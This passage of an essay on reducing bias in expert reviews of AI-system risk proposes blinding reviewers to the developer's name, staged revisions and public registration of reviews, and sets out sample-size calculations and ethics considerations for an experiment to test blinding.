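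It also helps to see which part of an estimate changed. The logs are evidence about whether staff do the checks, so they justify raising the probability that staff do them from 50% to 83%. Another reviewer might leave that probability at 50% but lower the risk without checks from 7% to 3%, feeling sure that Alder's engineers would cope. The overall estimate would also be 2%, but nothing in the logs supports that change.

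Written reasons can expose some bad revisions. In Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment, about three-quarters of the participants who had read the irrelevant details and raised their risk estimate cited those details to justify the increase. But a reviewer who defers to a company may not realise it, or may give a more respectable reason.

Freeman and Strömmer suggest imagining the same facts with different people involved. A reviewer could ask whether identical logs from a distrusted company would also have halved the estimate. People may not predict their own reactions well, so it would be better to give the logs and the summary to a few extra reviewers who never learn the developer's name. If their estimates fall by about as much as the panel's, the facts are probably enough to explain the revision.

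Some changes in judgment will be noise. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached different conclusions 10% of the time. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) cites another in which examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after receiving irrelevant information about the case, though some of those changes would probably have happened without it.

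### Failure points and remedies

Reviewers may anchor on their blind estimates, as the radiologists seem to have done. Otgaar and colleagues found that students acting as jurors also tended to stick to their tentative verdicts. Asking reviewers beforehand what would change their minds should help, because it makes revising look like keeping to a plan rather than admitting a mistake. Dror and colleagues propose limits on changes, which could make anchoring worse if they covered changes made after seeing the logs. For an AI review, it makes more sense to limit only the changes made after learning the developer's name, by requiring a new fact for each.

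An intermediary paid by the developer could favour it without lying, for example by leaving the most alarming transcripts out of the file. The remedy is to assign intermediaries at random and pay them a flat fee from a common pool, as Gujarat did with its pollution auditors. A second intermediary could also redo a random fifth of the files from the original material and compare the two versions.

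Staging also takes time. In the Alder example, preparing the file takes five days and the blind review takes 14. If the later stages take three days and the report another three, the whole review would take 25 days, within the 30 that the US order of June 2026 allows for government review. Recording an answer first didn't slow the radiologists down, so most of the extra time would come from preparing the file and reading the later material. The intermediary can save several days by starting on the file while the developer is still running its own tests.

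Finally, Alder could withhold a result it disliked. To prevent this, the intermediary could publicly register every review before it begins, listing the question and a publication date. The register would have to identify Alder by a code number at first, because reviewers could otherwise look up whose system they were judging. On the publication date, the intermediary would add Alder's name and publish whatever estimates it had, even if Alder had cancelled the review or the release.

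### The missing experiment

Suppose each expert judges one evidence file, identical except that it carries the true developer's name, no name or another developer's name. The number of experts needed in each group is then approximately

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the standardised difference between two groups. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

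Risk estimates can differ by large factors, so the researchers should compare the logarithms of the estimates. Suppose the standard deviation on that scale corresponds to a factor of four. If the name halves the typical estimate, from 4% to 2% for example, the effect size is $d=0.5$ and the trial needs 64 experts per group. If the name lowers a 4% estimate only to about 3%, the effect size is $d=0.2$ and the trial needs 400 per group, or 1,200 in all, which may be more than the number of qualified people in the world.

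Having each expert judge several files reduces this number. Some experts are harsher than others, and comparing an expert's scores for named files with the same expert's scores for unnamed ones cancels out that harshness. Averaging over several files also reduces noise. If each expert judges $m$ files under each kind of label, and an expert's scores on different files have a correlation of $\rho$ because of general harshness or leniency, the total number of experts needed is about

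$$N = \frac{16(1-\rho)}{m\,d^2}.$$

The last column of the table assumes nine files per expert, three under each kind of label, and a correlation of 0.3.

| Size of effect ($d$) | Where a similar effect appeared | Experts per group, one file each | Experts in total, nine files each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Largest allegiance effect in Murrie's experiment | 22 | 6 |
| 0.4 | Irrelevant details in Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment | 100 | 24 |
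| 0.2 | None of these, but a common benchmark for a small effect | 400 | 94 |

These totals are minimums, because six experts would be too few to represent the field, and the trial would need more people if names affected some experts much more than others. The researchers should rotate the labels so that each file appears equally often under each kind of label and no expert sees the same file twice. They should also spread the files over several days to discourage experts from comparing companies.

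At the end, the experts could learn the developer's true name for each file they had judged without one, and revise their estimates. If the revised estimates matched those of experts who had seen the true name from the start, the staged procedure would have preserved a blind estimate but left the final estimate just as biased. Asking the experts to judge some files a second time with no new information would show how much of the revision was random variation.

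To measure accuracy, the trial needs questions with answers that researchers can check later. Predictions of rare events are a poor choice because they require too many questions. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, scored as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose each event has a true probability of 10%, and blind experts say 10% while informed ones say 15%. The blind experts' average error is lower by only 0.0025, but the difference on any single question varies with a standard deviation of 0.03. Detecting the average difference with 80% power would take more than 1,100 independent questions.

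Measured quantities work much better. Experts could predict how often a new attack will get past a model's safeguards, and a second team could then try it 1,000 times. If it worked about 10% of the time, the true rate would probably be within two percentage points of the result. Experts could also predict how many days a company will take to fix a flaw that the researchers report. A developer's record could be useful evidence for that prediction, so the trial would fairly test whether knowing the developer's name improves accuracy.

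The false names show how much weight experts give to a name. They can't show whether blinding improves accuracy, because a false name isn't real evidence about the system. They also involve deception, which the American Psychological Association's ethics code allows only when a study has enough scientific value and no effective alternative is feasible. Researchers must also explain the deception as early as they can, preferably as soon as people finish taking part, and let them withdraw their data.

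An ethics committee should approve the plan, and the experts should agree beforehand to receive files in which some details may be false. The companies should consent too, because a leaked file could damage one of them by attributing another developer's test results to it. To reduce that risk, the researchers should keep the files on their own system. Nobody should use the estimates to make real decisions about a release. If the companies refused, the researchers could still compare estimates from files with true names and files with no names, which requires no false statements and can test whether blinding makes experts more accurate.
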